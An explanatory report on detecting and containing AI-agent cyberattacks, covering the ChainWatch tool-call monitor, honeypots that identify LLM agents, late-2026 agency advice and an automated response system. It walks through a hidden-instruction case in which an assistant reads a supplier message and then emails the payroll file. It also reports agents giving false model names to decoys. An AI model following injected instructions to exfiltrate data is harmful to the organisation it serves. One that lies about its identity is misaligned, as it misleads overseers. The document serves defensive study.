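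Backup programs, security scanners and a company's own AI agents also produce bursts of activity. In the first few minutes of an attack, it may not matter whether an AI agent or a simple script is responsible. If software is trying stolen passwords on hundreds of machines, the company needs to cut it off either way.

The name attached to web traffic is a poor guide to its source. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials* describes scanners that pose as AI companies' web crawlers while looking for files that often contain passwords. A defender who counted all traffic labeled as coming from an AI company would include many impostors.

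### Four harmless calls in the wrong order

Defenders can learn more from the order of events than from their speed. Suppose a firm's AI assistant can read shared files and send emails, and on two days it makes the same four tool calls.

| Call | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email a supplier | List the shared files |
| 2 | List the shared files | Open a message from the supplier |
| 3 | Open a message from the supplier | Read the payroll file |
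| 4 | Read the payroll file | Email the supplier |

A filter that checks each call separately would allow all eight, because the assistant has permission to make each one. Monday's email cannot contain anything from the payroll file, because the assistant has not read the file yet, but Tuesday's email can. The supplier's message may have contained hidden instructions to send the file.

Tuesday's order still doesn't prove theft. If the supplier handles the firm's payroll, an employee may have asked the agent to email the file. To tell the difference, a defender needs to know what the email contained and whether an employee requested it.

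### How ChainWatch would judge the sequence

Narayan and colleagues apply this idea in ChainWatch, their design for monitoring AI agents' tool calls and the responses to them. ChainWatch assigns each call to one of six stages: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement and exfiltration.

The software first turns each call into 20 numbers:

- Five record the kind of action: reading, writing, executing, using the network or changing a configuration.
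- One scores how sensitive the call's contents are, with passwords scoring higher than file locations.
- Four describe the flow of data, including whether the call reuses an earlier result or passes data between servers.
- Three cover timing: the gap since the last call, the rate of recent calls and the age of the session.
- Seven look for signs of tampering in the response, such as text that gives the model orders or a tool whose description has changed.

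ChainWatch cannot observe the stage of an attack directly, so it infers the stage with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a process that moves between unseen states and leaves visible evidence at each step. The model uses one set of probabilities for moving from stage to stage and another for the kind of call each stage tends to produce. ChainWatch then finds the stages that best explain the calls.

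For example, suppose an agent lists its tools, which counts as reconnaissance, and then reads some stored passwords. Is the second call trust building (stage 2) or escalation (stage 4)? Say the model gives a 40 percent chance of moving from stage 1 to stage 2 and a 2 percent chance of moving to stage 4. If reading passwords is ten times as typical of stage 4, with likelihoods of 0.50 and 0.05, the scores are:

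- stage 2: 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020
- stage 4: 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.010

The model would assign the call to stage 2, even though the call itself looks more like escalation. If the call were 50 times as typical of stage 4 as of stage 2 (0.50 against 0.01), stage 4 would score higher, at 0.010 against 0.004.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a conflict between the model and one of the detection rules. Narayan and colleagues want the model to treat jumps of more than two stages as unlikely, yet the rule looks for sudden jumps, and two of their example attacks contain jumps of three stages. If the probabilities are badly chosen, the model could smooth out the jumps that the rule is meant to detect. The paper leaves the exact values to be estimated from real data.

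Five rules then examine the stages of the ten most recent calls.

| Pattern | Response |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance followed directly by access to sensitive data | Warn a person |
| Sensitive data moving across two or more servers | Warn a person |
| A jump of two or more stages | Warn a person |
| A late-stage read, soon followed by a network call that carries the data | Block the call |
| A change to a configuration late in the sequence | Block the call |

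On Tuesday, ChainWatch might label the assistant's calls as stages 1, 2, 4 and 6. Reading the payroll file would trigger a warning about the jump from stage 2 to stage 4, and ChainWatch would block the email if it contained payroll data. Monday's order might trigger the same warning when the assistant read the file, but ChainWatch would block nothing.

### How good the evidence for ChainWatch is

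The only evidence for the ChainWatch design is five attack scenarios that Narayan and colleagues traced by hand, assigning the feature values themselves. The scenarios were a fraudulent bank transfer, theft of private code, redirection of a user's messages, an attack spreading from one agent to another, and theft of stored login details. They conclude that ChainWatch would raise its most serious alert in all five.

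This does not follow from their own rules in the message case. The only rule they apply there covers jumps between stages, and it produces a warning without blocking anything. The redirection would go ahead while a person reviewed the warning.

All five scenarios are attacks, so they can't show how often ChainWatch would raise false alarms. If a company's assistants ran 10,000 sessions a day and ChainWatch wrongly blocked 1 percent of them, it would interrupt 100 legitimate tasks a day. Employees might soon ask for it to be switched off. Narayan and colleagues acknowledge that their rule about several servers could flag normal business work, and say no existing dataset has the labelled sequences needed for a proper test.

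ChainWatch also protects only the organisation that installs it. It could detect that a company's assistant had been hijacked, but it could not monitor an attacker's own agent, because the attacker would have no reason to install it. The victim would have to reconstruct that agent's sequence of actions from records of logins, file access and network traffic, which come from different systems and are harder to connect.

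### Decoys that identify AI agents

A honeypot is a decoy computer that defenders set up to attract attackers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to it, so its operator does not have to separate attacks from ordinary work. It is harder to tell whether a visitor is a person, a script or an AI agent.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, tried to detect AI agents with decoys at ten internet addresses in several countries. The decoys displayed text containing hidden instructions, which a simple script would ignore but a language model might follow. A person might follow them too, so the researchers also measured response times. Their own test agents usually answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read and type.

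In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts, and the researchers classed eight of them, about one in a million, as potential AI agents. One script can make thousands of attempts, so this figure is not the proportion of attackers who used AI. The eight may also include people. In one of the two cases the paper describes, the visitor often took more than ten seconds between commands, and the researchers thought it was probably a person.

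The method could also have missed agents that ignored the hidden instructions. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) write in *Say Shibboleth* that newer models are increasingly resistant to such tricks and may recognise them as a sign of a trap. The count is also about two years old and predates ARTEX, so it is useful mainly as a historical baseline.

*Say Shibboleth* uses decoys that hold something an attacker would want, such as login details, and require the visitor to complete some ordinary-looking work first. That work includes writing text, and different models have recognisable writing habits. Other parts of the decoy test how the software around the model behaves.

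The method picked the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92 percent of cases, depending on the decoy, compared with about 7 percent for random guessing. In a separate test, it identified the right scaffold out of four in 92 percent of runs. In 32 percent of runs, the agent gave at least one false name when a decoy asked which model it was. When the researchers told six models to hide their identity, the agents' writing still provided useful clues.

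These figures come from laboratory tests of how well the method distinguishes one model from another, and do not measure how well it separates agents from people or scripts on the open internet. The method identifies the attacker's software, which many unrelated groups may share. Defenders could use it to see which models attackers prefer and test their own systems against those. This would be especially useful for open-weight models, since no provider can count their malicious users.

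### What the agencies advised in late 2026

By November 2026, CISA had responded to many incidents involving attack frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It writes that the frameworks let attackers target more organisations and try more routes, faster, without changing their techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) makes the same argument in its title.

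CISA recommends that organisations expose fewer systems to the internet, install updates promptly, use login checks that resist phishing, limit what each account can do, divide the network into separate parts, and store logs where an attacker cannot alter them. *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* (Geller, 2026) describes many of these as the agency's longstanding best practices. Guidance from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, also recommends reducing internet exposure, monitoring for suspicious behaviour and preparing a response plan.

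The same measures would have helped Ireland's health service in 2021. On content alone, the advice of late 2026 is mostly ordinary good practice.

The main change is the demand for speed. Google's guidance of 30 October is about what its Threat Intelligence Group calls "machine-speed intrusions". *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that the FBI followed CISA's alert with Countershift, a six-step programme that aims to help organisations respond faster and report attacks sooner. On 1 December, the NCSC told organisations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

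Patching within hours would help most against newly published flaws, but most of the flaws in Sophos' cases were old enough that even monthly updates would have closed them. Very fast patching is also risky, since a hospital that installs an untested update may break a system its staff depend on.

Martin reports that the NCSC says good practice could prevent nearly every attack it has seen. This strongly supports basic security measures, but the agency can only judge attacks that somebody noticed, so its sample is less likely to include quiet intrusions and attacks that exploit unknown flaws.

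One week later, AISI reported that two AI models had solved its hardest cyber range, which had no planted flaw. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that such progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". An organisation cannot patch a flaw that nobody has reported, but it can take an unnecessary system off the internet. If agents become good at finding new flaws in real networks, reducing exposure will matter more relative to patching.

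### Deciding in advance what to shut down

CISA also recommends that organisations choose people who can take "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an attack. Preapproval saves the time a security team would otherwise spend finding a manager to authorise disconnecting a server.

The hypothetical three-hour database theft from the discussion of ATT&CK shows how response time affects the outcome. Suppose an alarm goes off when the agent reads the password. If the team isolates the server within five minutes, the agent has logged in but copied nothing. If approval to isolate it takes two hours, the agent has copied the records but not yet sent them out. If the team waits until morning, the agent has already sent them out.

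At night, responding within five minutes would probably require software that the organisation trusted to choose the right action. David Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

In *AgentSOC*, Roy and Singh (2026) propose a system that would act alone in some cases and refer others to a person. They cite surveys in which large security teams receive more than 100,000 alerts a day and leave nearly 70 percent uninvestigated. Their system groups related alerts, and a language model suggests several explanations for them. The system then checks each explanation against a map of the network and its permissions to rule out impossible attack paths.

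It ranks the possible responses with a formula:

score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

In the paper's example, an attacker has stolen a finance employee's login and is moving towards a database. Isolating the employee's computer scores 0.92 for containment and 0.15 for impact, for an overall score of 0.599. Disabling the account scores 0.84 and 0.30, for an overall score of 0.498, so the system ranks isolation higher. If the computer controlled medical equipment and the impact of isolating it rose to 0.80, the overall score for isolation would fall to 0.404, and disabling the account would be the better choice. An organisation can set the weights for containment and impact before an attack and send any high-impact action to an analyst.

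The prototype processed its example in about half a second, which would be fast enough to respond to the invented database theft. Roy and Singh used 5,000 real login records but a made-up network of 50 machines, and they describe one example in detail. Their test does not establish how often the system would recognise a real attack or disconnect an innocent employee.
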